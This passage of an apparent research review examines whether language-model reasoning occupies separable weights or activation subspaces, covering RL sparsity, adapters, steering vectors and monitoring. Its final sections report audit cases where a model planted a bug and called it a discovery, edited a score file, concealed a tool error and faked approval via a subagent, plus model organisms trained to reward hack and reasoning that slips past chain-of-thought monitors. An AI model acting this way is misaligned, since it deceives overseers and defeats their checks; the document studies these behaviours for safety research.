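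Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* connects its work to a proposal by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy to strip knowledge out of a model and keep a "cognitive core". The edit is a step in that direction, but it doesn't show how large such a core would be. It changed only six matrices, leaving every attention head and 29 of the 32 layers intact, so logic may have survived because most of the network was unchanged. Curvature may also not be essential for suppressing recitation. In the 7B model, deleting components by their size in W, without using any text, worked almost as well, though Merullo and colleagues don't report how that edit affected reasoning.

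### What reinforcement learning changes

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of ten public models before and after reinforcement learning. Some of these models had learned to reason and others to match human preferences. Depending on the model, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason in about 8,000 training steps, 86% had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts, left only 6–15% of weights unchanged.

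The changes were sparse, but they were spread over nearly all layers and matrices and were not confined to a low-rank subspace. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank of the changes exceeded 99% of the maximum. A matrix can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has nonzero entries in about 0.02% of its positions, but its rank is 4,096, the maximum.

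In two training runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model. The new model scored slightly higher than the original on the MATH500 benchmark (72.2% compared with 69.8%).

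Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. Models usually store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a single update to a weight w is lost to rounding if it is smaller than about |w|/256. A weight of 0.1 stays the same unless the update exceeds roughly 0.0004, and the small learning rates of reinforcement learning often produce smaller updates. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that the apparent sparsity largely disappears when these updates are no longer lost. But it finds that the larger updates consistently fall in the same parts of a given model, whatever the dataset or training recipe, so rounding doesn't fully explain the pattern.

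The high rank calls for similar caution because rank counts even very weak directions. If a change has one direction of strength 100 and 4,095 directions of strength 0.01, its rank is 4,096, although a single direction accounts for almost all of it. Rounding scattered entries of a rank-one change to zero can produce such weak directions. A participation ratio for the changes would be more informative than their rank.

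Mukherjee and colleagues also tested why the changes are sparse. The main cause is that the model trains on text similar to what it would already have written, which has little to do with reasoning. Even supervised fine-tuning left 91% of the weights unchanged when the model trained on its own correct solutions. Reinforcement-style preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

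### Training only a few numbers

Comparing weights shows what training changed, but not how much it had to change. To find that out, researchers freeze the model and train a small addition to it, often a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds a product of two narrow matrices, BA, to a weight matrix. At rank one, this product is baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. The adapter takes the dot product of the input with a, multiplies b by the result, and adds that to the output.

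*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that, on three reasoning benchmarks, rank-one adapters gave Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct 73–90% of the improvement from training all its weights. "Rank one" applies to each weight matrix separately. The model has 448 adapters across its layers, each with its own pair of directions, so together they are far from a single reasoning direction.

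The directions of a higher-rank adapter are even harder to interpret. For any invertible matrix M, BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA), so infinitely many sets of directions give exactly the same model. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) points out that rank-one adapters avoid this problem, but each direction then has to represent everything that training changed in its matrix, so it mixes several meanings.

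Adapters can be much smaller than this. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K by training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, the same as 26 letters of plain text. Instructions for school mathematics would not fit in that space, so the model must have had nearly all of the ability beforehand. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

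Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues made the addition even simpler in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025). They added one steering vector to the residual stream after each layer and trained only these vectors with reinforcement learning. These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B-It |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, tokens chosen at random by probability | 14.3 | 11.7 |
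| Original model, always the likeliest token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| With trained steering vectors | 42.9 | 25.8 |
| With all weights trained | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors recovered almost all of the improvement. But always choosing the most likely token, with no training, recovered about a third of it in Qwen and two thirds in Llama. Training worked partly by stopping the model from picking unlikely tokens, particularly in Llama.

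The vector for Qwen's last layer, trained by itself, raised the score from 14.3 to 29.4, mostly by making the model begin its answers with "To". Adding "To" to the start of the original model's answers produced about three quarters of that gain. A researcher who saw only the benchmark scores might have called this vector a direction for mathematical reasoning.

Vectors at middle layers worked better. The best single ones scored about 40, though Sinii and colleagues haven't fully explained how they work. But none of these vectors can hold a step of the reasoning, because each is the same for every problem and every token. Adding the same vector to all activations at a layer doesn't change the differences between them, so the information about the particular problem and the number of dimensions it occupies at that layer stay the same.

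### Skills that the base model already has

If such small additions are enough, the base model (the version before reasoning training) presumably already has most of the skills. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea directly in nine pairs of models, each with a base model and a "thinking model", a version trained to reason at length.

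The researchers sorted the thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and trained a steering vector for each kind in the base model. The base model then wrote the solutions. Wherever the thinking model would have chosen a different next token, the thinking model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model.

This hybrid closed about 76% of the gap between the base model and the thinking model when the thinking model had been trained with reinforcement learning. For the largest pair, it raised the GSM8K score from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the thinking model, while adding a vector at only about 12% of tokens. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. The hybrid closed only 11% of the gap when the thinking model had been trained to imitate another model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues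 conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones.

The conclusion about reinforcement learning fits the other evidence well, though the 76% somewhat overstates how well the method works. It averages over easy and hard benchmarks, and for the two largest reinforcement-trained pairs, recovery on the harder ones was only 49–60%. The hybrid also requires more than a base model and a few vectors. The entire thinking model runs alongside the base model, and the points where they disagree indicate where the base model is about to go wrong. When Venhoff and colleagues steered the smaller of two models at random positions instead, the gain vanished.

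The conclusion about imitation is less certain, and Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may just be worse at capturing what a model learns from it. A model trained by imitation also has to learn the other model's wording, which could explain some of the larger weight changes that Mukherjee and colleagues and Morris and colleagues found.

These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning adds little, but not that reasoning is compact. A teacher can raise a student's marks by saying to write out the working, though that instruction contains none of the mathematics. Similarly, 13 numbers or the word "To" may activate abilities that the model acquired throughout its initial training and that depend on billions of weights. To learn how many dimensions those abilities use, we still have to intervene on the activations.

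### Does reasoning sit in the output projection?

In *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, Shao and Wu (2025) use weight changes to propose that the output projection matrix in each attention layer dominates a model's reasoning ability, while the other parts mainly handle fluent conversation. This matrix takes what the attention heads have gathered from earlier tokens and writes it to the residual stream.

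They compared Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on written reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the output projections had changed at least twice as much as any other type of matrix. The part that changed most isn't necessarily the most important, so they also ran three kinds of intervention.

Shao and Wu transplanted the trained output projections into the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which then solved six of 30 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, up from two. The fully trained version solved seven. When they transplanted other parts instead, the model solved none. The result is striking, but the gain is only four problems, and the transplant brought no notable improvement at 7 billion parameters. Shao and Wu attribute this to a mismatch between the two larger models' normalisation settings.

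They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning examples, with some of the weights frozen:

| Weights trained | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| Input and output vocabulary | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| Vocabulary and output projections | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| All | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |

The output projections were enough for much of the improvement. But Shao and Wu did not test training only the feed-forward blocks or only the other attention matrices, so their results don't show that the output projections are special. The steering-vector results suggest that other parts would also be enough, since Sinii and colleagues got nearly the full benefit of reinforcement learning with every output projection frozen.

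Finally, Shao and Wu disabled one type of matrix at a time in layers 5 to 30 and checked whether the model could still hold a conversation. It still could when they disabled the output projections, which they take as a sign that these matrices matter less for conversation. However, setting the output projections to zero removes everything that attention contributes in those layers. Setting the value matrices to zero does the same, because the output projections then receive only zeros. The two edits produce equivalent networks, so this test can't single out the output projections. Shao and Wu also judged the replies from a few examples and didn't check whether the damaged model could still reason, although they propose a division between conversation and reasoning.

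Even if they were right, the result would not be evidence that reasoning occupies a compact subspace, because the output projections of the 32-billion-parameter model contain about 1.7 billion weights and can together write to every dimension of the residual stream.

### How many parameters a style of reasoning takes

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the word "dimension" in yet another sense. For them, the intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a model reaches a chosen accuracy:

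d_int = min {d : accuracy(d) ≥ τ}

They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B on the same school mathematics problems with solutions in 14 different styles. For each style, they tried adapters of 30 sizes and recorded the smallest one that reached 63% accuracy on the training problems. The table gives six of the styles, with accuracy averaged over six sets of test problems:

| Style of solution | Parameters needed | Test accuracy |
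|---|---|---|
| A program that a computer then runs | 1.5 million | 46.2% |
| Ordinary written reasoning | 2.1 million | 42.0% |
| One or two sentences | 3.9 million | 32.6% |
| One or two sentences plus two irrelevant steps | 533 million | 26.3% |
| Filler text, then the answer | 2,730 million | 8.2% |
| The answer only | 5,246 million | 7.2% |

The last figure is for the largest adapter tested, which has more parameters than the model because it stores two matrices for every one it modifies. Across all 14 styles, the rank correlation between low intrinsic dimension and high test accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.75 in the smaller Gemma-3 1B. Length alone predicted accuracy poorly. Mixing in solutions with wrong answers raised the number of parameters needed for ordinary written reasoning from 2.1 million to 257 million.

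Prasad and colleagues infer that good written reasoning makes a task easier to compress. Each written step follows from the previous ones by a simple rule, whereas a model that gives only the answer has to learn the whole calculation at once. But on a group of puzzles about rotating cubes, number sequences and counting rectangles, giving only the answer needed the fewest parameters (0.4 million) and gave the best accuracy.

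The intrinsic dimension measures how much training has to change a model, so it depends on what the model could already do. Solution styles to which the original model assigned higher probability also led to better results, with a correlation of 0.82, which matches Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that familiar text requires fewer changes. The intrinsic dimension also depends on the training method. Using reinforcement learning, Morris and colleagues needed 13 parameters to do well on the same kind of problem, about 100,000 times fewer than the lowest figure here, though with a different model and target. The intrinsic dimension is therefore useful for comparing ways of writing solutions, but it doesn't measure how many activation dimensions a model uses while it reasons.

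### Separation by design

Developers could try to build a separate reasoning component instead of searching for one in a finished model. *Tina* (2025) describes small models in which reinforcement learning trains only a low-rank adapter, so a developer can switch the additional reasoning behaviour on and off without storing two full models. Shao and Wu likewise suggest swapping in different output projections for reasoning and for specialised subjects.

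These designs separate only what the last stage of training adds, not reasoning itself, from the rest of the model. Tina starts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has already learned to reason in writing, so the model would still reason with the adapter switched off. The adapter also can't work without the rest of the network.

The performance lost by confining the addition varies a good deal. Sinii and colleagues' vectors came within a point of full training, the rank-one adapters lost 10–27% of the improvement, and training only the output projections and vocabulary lowered the GPQA score by seven points. These figures don't measure how much performance would drop if reasoning itself were confined. To estimate that, developers would have to restrict reasoning to one module from the start of training, show that removing the module ends the reasoning but leaves recall and grammar intact,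 and compare the complete model with an ordinary one of the same size.

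## Steering reasoning by changing activations

A single vector trained with reinforcement learning can raise a model's mathematics scores. Researchers can also make vectors without training, by comparing activations, and add them while the model runs. If reasoning is separable, the right vector should change reasoning without affecting other abilities.

A steering vector can change the style of a model's written reasoning, such as how often the model expresses doubt, or the length of that reasoning. It can also change the content, meaning which operation the model carries out or which result it uses next, and the accuracy of the answers. Some of these can change without the others. For example, a model may express doubt more often and write twice as much but still give the same answers.

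### Making a steering vector

The usual method needs one set of passages that show a behaviour and another set for comparison. The steering vector u is the difference between their average activations at one layer:

u = average of h with the behaviour − average of h in the comparison set

While the model runs, researchers add a multiple of this vector to its activations:

h → h + αu

A positive α should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative α should weaken it. Unlike ablation, this shifts every activation by the same amount.

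For example, suppose the first number of an activation is 1 when a model is about to backtrack (drop its approach and try another) and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for hard problems and 0 for easy ones. Three of four backtracking passages come from hard problems, but only one of four comparison passages does. The averages are (1, 0.75) and (0, 0.25), so their difference, the steering vector u, is (1, 0.5). Adding u to (0, 0), an easy problem that is going smoothly, gives (1, 0.5). The model now backtracks, but it also treats the problem as harder than it is. A steering vector contains every average difference between the two sets, intended or not.

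### Doubt, backtracking and length

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), the group that built the hybrid of base and thinking models, also made steering vectors for individual reasoning habits in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*. They used three models that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its large model R1. GPT-4o labelled the steps in the models' solutions to 500 tasks. For each kind of step, the researchers averaged the activations over the labelled passages and subtracted the average for all the solutions. They then picked the layer where adding the vector should most change the model's next word, excluding early layers where the vectors resembled those of particular tokens.

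Venhoff and colleagues tried vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples on 50 new tasks. Adding a vector increased the share of text showing that behavior, and subtracting it reduced the share. They show the sizes of these effects only in a plot and don't report whether the answers became more accurate.

The vectors clearly changed the style of reasoning. They may also have changed its content, since a model that backtracks tries another approach. But GPT-4o judged the behaviour from the text, so a model that only wrote "Wait, maybe not" more often would also have counted as showing the behaviour. The vectors for uncertainty and backtracking partly overlap. The researchers also scaled each vector to the length of the average activation, which is a strong intervention because adding a perpendicular vector of that length turns the average activation by 45 degrees.

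Labels taken from text can be unreliable guides to what a model is about to do. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examines SEAL, an older method that finds moments of reflection by keywords such as "wait" and "verify". SEAL found 541 such moments in one small model's solutions to 100 mathematics problems. Zhuang and colleagues had the model continue ten times from the text just before each moment. The behaviour never recurred in 54% of cases, and it recurred at least eight times in only 36 cases (6.7%).

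They made a new vector from these 36 stable moments, removed some directions that reflect the subject of the question, and subtracted the result to suppress reflection. These are the results on the MATH-500 benchmark:

| Version | Accuracy | Average words | Reflection keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 60.8% | 1,547 | 39.1 |
| Prompt asking for less reflection | 67.2% | 1,116 | 24.3 |
| SEAL vector | 73.4% | 1,103 | 10.3 |
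| Vector from stable moments | 78.4% | 1,008 | 10.7 |

The same vector also raised the accuracy of two sibling models, by 15.4 and 8.6 percentage points.

The vector shortened the model's reasoning, which probably explains much of the gain in accuracy, because the model had to finish within 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered model scored only 18.2%, so it misses many answers when it runs out of tokens. A vector that only made the model stop sooner would raise the score without improving its reasoning. Comparing accuracy without a token limit would separate the effect of shorter reasoning from that of better reasoning.

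Zhuang and colleagues argue that stable moments give better vectors because averaging over all detected moments dilutes the signal. They found that the behaviour follows only 16.7% of the detected moments, so by their account the average contains only 16.7% of the behaviour's full signal, which noise can obscure. Their control casts doubt on this. Averages over fewer examples are noisier, so if noise were the problem, vectors made from 36 random moments should have done much worse than SEAL's vector from all 541, but they did equally well. The stable moments may instead be of a different kind, such as loops in which the model repeatedly checks the same result.

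### One direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared questions that need reasoning, such as school mathematics, with questions that need recall, such as facts about well-known people and places. They used GPT-4o's ratings to sort the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, into these two groups. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the question.

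A question's position along this direction closely followed GPT-4o's rating, with a rank correlation of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B. Programming tasks, which need both abilities, fell in between. The researchers then added the vector for reasoning questions and subtracted it for recall questions, after tuning the strength on separate questions. These are some of the accuracies before and after, in percent:

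| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro, recall | PopQA (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 |

The vector improved correctness, but the large gains were all on one multiple-choice exam. The models were base models without instruction training, so some of the improvement may have come from answering in the right format. The method also requires someone to know in advance what kind of question the model faces.

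Hong and colleagues also tested GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Suppressing the direction reduced accuracy more on these new versions than on the originals, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals. The larger drop is better evidence that the direction affects general methods of solution. Another test provides much weaker evidence. Steering raised accuracy from 0% to 21% on 184 questions selected because LLaMA3-8B had answered them wrongly and their activations lay on the "wrong" side. Since every answer was wrong to begin with, no disturbance could have lowered the score.

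The activations come from the end of the question, before the model starts its answer, so the direction may represent the type of question rather than the reasoning that follows. Pushing the models away from reasoning steadily improved their answers to the MMLU-Pro recall questions. This fits poorly with the idea of a separable core, because weakening a separate reasoning subspace should have left recall unchanged.

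### A subspace shared by words and symbols

A logical argument can appear in ordinary language ("Rex is a dog; all dogs bark; so Rex barks") or in symbols (dog(rex); ∀x (dog(x) → barks(x)); barks(rex)). Fang, Thai and Lei (2026), in *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, looked for directions that vary in the same way in both forms. They averaged each proof's activations over its tokens, which gave a vector x for the version in words and a vector y for the version in symbols. Then they used canonical correlation analysis, which searches for a pair of directions a and b that

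maximise corr(a·x, b·y)

across all the proofs. If three proofs give a·x = 1, 2 and 4 and b·y = 10, 20 and 40, the correlation is 1, the maximum, although the scales differ. The method then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Fang and colleagues kept 32 of the directions for the version in words and turned them into a subspace with projection matrix P.

While the model writes out its reasoning, they strengthen what each activation already has in the subspace:

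h → h + λ‖h‖ × Ph/‖Ph‖

For h = (3, 4), a subspace along the first axis and λ = 0.2, the length of h is 5, so the method adds 0.2 × 5 = 1 to the first number and gives (4, 4). Unlike a fixed steering vector, the added vector differs from token to token, but its size doesn't depend on how much of the activation lies in the subspace. For h = (0.1, 5), the method also adds about 1 to the first number, which makes it about eleven times as large even though very little of the activation was in the subspace.

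Fang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on four sets of logic problems. Steering raised accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and problem set, by 1.6 to 11 percentage points. The largest gain was for Phi-3-Mini on five-step PrOntoQA problems, from 59.6% to 70.6%. Putting three worked examples in the prompt gave higher accuracy than steering in 11 combinations and lower accuracy in eight.

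In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, random directions did not reliably help, and steering in the opposite direction sharply reduced accuracy. Steering with the subspace fitted to PrOntoQA also improved the model's accuracy by 3 to 4.4 points on exam-style logic questions, which is good evidence that the subspace contains more than that dataset's invented vocabulary. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, hardly changed (65.2% before and 65.0% after), but one test on one model can't show that steering leaves recall and arithmetic unharmed.

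The subspace still may not be mainly about logic. Names and categories, such as "Rex" and "dog" in the example, had the largest share of their activations inside it, while words such as "not" and "every" had less. The two versions of a proof share their subject matter as well as their logic, and either can produce a high correlation. The share of the activation in the subspace also only weakly predicted whether a solution was correct, with an AUROC of about 0.65 at the best layer.

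Steering changed the style and length of the reasoning as well as its correctness. Llama 3.1 8B used "think", "know" and "assume" 16.7% less often and "so" 18.3% more often. Solutions that had been right became about two steps longer, and those that had been wrong became about ten steps shorter. Fang and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model had not finished within 1,024 tokens. As with the suppression of reflection, part of the gain may therefore come from stopping loops before the limit.

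### Vectors for single operations

In *AlgoTrace* (listed by ICML 2026 as *Algorithmic Primitives and Compositional Geometry of Reasoning in Language Models*), Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2025) tried to steer the content of reasoning. Their main task was the travelling salesperson problem, finding the shortest route through several cities. They sorted the activations of Microsoft's Phi-4 model into 50 clusters and named each cluster after the text around its tokens. For one cluster, this text described always going to the nearest city next. To make a vector for a cluster, they averaged what 35 selected attention heads wrote to the residual stream at the cluster's tokens.

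They then added the vectors while Phi-4 solved new problems. The table shows changes relative to the unsteered model:

| Vector added | Share of nearest-city routes | Routes proposed | Verification words | Comparison words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest city | +56% | +72% | +104% | +126% |
| Propose a route | +5% | +144% | +25% | +12% |
| Compute a distance | +22% | +37% | +199% | +79% |
| Compare and verify | +38% | +44% | +655% | +1,104% |

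Each vector for a named operation had a strong effect on the matching behaviour, but most also changed the other behaviours. The vector for the nearest city also led the model to propose more routes and check more. Each figure is the largest effect across six layers and several strengths, so random variation alone would make many of them positive. The measures count what the model does and don't record whether it finds the shortest route.

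A smaller experiment by Lippl and colleagues gives cleaner evidence. They made two vectors from a simple task with short paths, one for naming the first point on a path and one for naming the last. They then added these vectors to Phi-4's activations while it was solving travelling salesperson problems, just after it had mentioned a route. The "first" vector made the model mention the first city more often but not the last, and the "last" vector did the reverse. The vectors had these specific effects even though the task was quite different from the one they came from.

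Vectors for different tasks can sometimes be combined. One task required finding the end of a path, another required picking the larger of two rewards, and a third required both. Adding the sum of the vectors for the first two tasks to Llama-3-8B's activations let it do the third without worked examples almost as well as it normally did with them. This failed in some other models.

### Side effects and reliability

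When Sharma and colleagues deleted the subspace for one kind of refusal, the side effects on other kinds averaged 91–96% of the intended effect in three models. Random subspaces had effects 147 to 319 times smaller. Comparing a subspace with random ones can therefore show that it influences the model's behavior, but provides very little evidence about whether it affects only its target.

The side effects were probably so large partly because the deleted subspaces still contained the general decision to refuse. Sharma and colleagues removed that shared part from the subspaces before measuring their overlap, but not before deleting them. Deleting a subspace for one kind of logical judgement could likewise affect other judgements if it also contains a general "yes" or "no". The study covered refusal and flattery, so its figures don't apply directly to reasoning.

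*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering is useful in practice by comparing five or six steering methods with prompting in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. To improve reasoning, they derived vectors from the difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and the model's own solutions. These vectors also contain the difference in writing style between GPT-5.1 and the steered model.

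On 280 new problems from MATH500, the best steering method for each model added eight correct answers in Qwen, nine in Llama and two in Gemma. Choosing the best method after seeing the results overstates even these small gains. The gains also transferred unevenly to harder competitions. In Qwen, no steering method improved accuracy on AMC 2023, but one raised the number of correct answers on AIME 2024 from three to eight out of 30. In Llama, the method that helped most on AMC 2023 lowered the AIME score from two correct answers to one.

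Cai and colleagues also tried to shorten written reasoning without losing accuracy. The table compares a prompt asking for brevity with the steering method that shortened the reasoning most:

| Model | Accuracy before | With the prompt | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6% | 77.0%, 41.5% shorter | 81.8%, 3.2% shorter |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.6% | 47.2%, 29.6% shorter | 33.8%, 22.8% shorter |
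| Gemma-2-9B-it | 48.4% | 43.8%, 38.4% shorter | 48.4%, 2.3% shorter |

In Cai and colleagues' tests, steering either barely changed the length of the reasoning or did serious damage. Zhuang and colleagues, by contrast, shortened reasoning by about a third and raised accuracy. They took their vector from the model's own reasoning, applied it only at certain paragraph breaks, and used a small model that often reached its length limit because it checked its work too much. Cai and colleagues didn't test that method, so their results don't contradict the earlier gain, but they do show that an ordinary steering vector can't be relied on to produce the same result in another model.

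### Why a vector that works need not mark the reasoning

A successful steering vector tells us little about where a model reasons, because many vectors can have the same effect. For a small push, the change in any output score is roughly

change ≈ α(u·g)

where g is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. If g = (2, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 5, 0) and (1, 0, −5) all raise the score by 2α. The second and third vectors point mostly along dimensions that don't affect the score at all. A researcher who tests only one of them can't tell which part of it did the work.

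Even the part of an activation change that produces the effect may control reasoning without being part of it. Suppose a model keeps checking its answer as long as the first number of its activation is positive, and does all its calculations with the other numbers. Subtracting from the first number ends the checking sooner. Under a token limit, this can raise accuracy a great deal, even though no calculation uses that number.

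A steering vector can also affect written reasoning through the words it makes the model produce. If it makes the model write "Wait", that word becomes part of the model's input and may lead it to reconsider its answer even after the steering stops. Sinii and colleagues found a similar effect when adding "To" to the start of an answer reproduced most of the gain from a trained vector. Inserting the word that the vector likely promotes into an unsteered model's text is therefore an easy and useful control.

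A change in content is better evidence of where the reasoning is located than a general rise in accuracy, which has too many possible causes. The evidence is especially good when the change has to be specific. The vectors for the first and last city each produced one predictable change, as did the J-space swaps that replaced one intermediate result with another.

### Changing silent thoughts through training

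Anthropic also tried to change a model's unspoken reasoning by training it instead of adding a vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.) describes *counterfactual reflection training*, which teaches a model what to say if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. If the J-space holds both what a model might say and what it reasons with, this training should change the model's behaviour even when nobody interrupts.

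The researchers took 10,000 unfinished tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5 and added a question to each, such as what the most honest action would be. The model wrote a reflection using 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then removed the principles from the examples and trained the model only on the reflections, so the training never showed it how to finish a task honestly.

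They tested the model without any request to reflect. On one benchmark, an agent had failed to find a bug in some software, planted one itself and now had to report on its progress. The other benchmark gave the model a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Another model scored the answers for dishonesty, from 0 to 1. After the training, the J-lens showed words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more often before the model answered, so the researchers also deleted the directions for such words:

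| Benchmark and model | Normal | Ethical directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Planted bug, before training | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planted bug, after training | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions, before training | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instructions, after training | 0.05 | 0.23 |

For the planted bug, deletion undid almost the whole improvement and didn't affect the untrained model, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. For the hidden instructions, deletion made both models more dishonest and shrank the gap between them only from 0.33 to 0.25, so about three quarters of the training's effect still remained.

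The result has a simpler explanation than the workspace theory Gurnee and colleagues think it supports. Training on thousands of ethical reflections could make a model more honest in general, just as other training often carries over to similar situations. The model would then represent honesty more strongly, and deleting those representations would make it less honest, whether or not they belong to a shared workspace. Attaching the same reflections to unrelated tasks would test this explanation, because the workspace theory predicts a larger effect when the reflections fit the situation.

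## Monitoring a model through its internal reasoning

Monitoring a model only requires reading its activations, so it avoids the side effects of steering. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it works as intended. Much of this evidence comes from written reasoning, which developers often use a second model to check.

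Written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and some changes in architecture, so it will probably keep growing.

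A monitor could rely on a reasoning core only if dangerous reasoning passed through that core, ordinary text caused few false alarms, and the readings kept their meaning as developers trained the model further. Necessity is the most important claim of the subspace hypothesis for monitoring, because a model that can't reason without certain directions can't form a plan without leaving some trace in them. Sufficiency matters less, since a monitor can use a trace without rebuilding the whole computation.

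The logic subspace in Qwen and Gemma would be of little use even if it met all these conditions. It seems to encode whether a conclusion follows, and a plan to deceive someone can be logical. The J-lens is more promising because it produces words, which indicate what the reasoning is about. Anthropic has tried it in alignment audits, which look for behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend.

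### What the J-lens showed during audits

In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 could search for anything it was curious about and chose recent interpretability research. The auditor, another AI model, returned invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. Opus 4.5 didn't mention these results and reported made-up research progress instead. Its answer alone didn't show whether it had overlooked the results or distrusted them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens showed "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" while the model was reading the invented results. The model had apparently taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through retrieved text.

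Four more cases come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

| Situation | What the model did | Words in the J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| It couldn't find a bug in a codebase | Decided to plant one and present it as a discovery | "panic", then "fake" |
| It had to improve a system's performance score | Edited the score file | "manipulation", "realistic" |
| A tool returned a wrong value | Used the right value without saying so | "hiding", "secret" |
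| An action needed approval | Had a subagent approve it and treated this as a human's approval | "fake", "fraud", "unsafe" |

In the score file case, Anthropic interprets "realistic" as a sign that the model was trying to make the false numbers look plausible. The transcript alone shows the edit but not the intention behind it.

These cases show that the J-lens can be informative, but not how often it is, because researchers chose them knowing from the transcripts that something had gone wrong. The words also need interpreting. "Fake" referred to someone else's deception in the search-results case and to the model's own in the planted-bug case. "Hiding" appeared before the tool had returned its wrong value, so a monitor that searched for that word would have raised an alarm before the model had anything to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described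 the tool calls as private.

### Two models with planted faults

A fairer test compares a model that is known to be misaligned with one that isn't. Other researchers at Anthropic had trained two misaligned models, called model organisms, for such purposes. One had learned to reward hack, passing coding tests by cheating instead of doing the task. The researchers had fine-tuned it on invented documents that described particular cheats, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and finally given it safety training. Afterwards it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on code as an agent.

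Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests, such as writing a function that checks credit card numbers, to the model at each of the three stages and to a baseline that had gone through none of them. They forced each answer to begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" reached the top ten in the J-lens at that point. Almost none did in the baseline, but many did in the misaligned model at every stage, even though the requests contained no sign of deception and half of them didn't mention tests.

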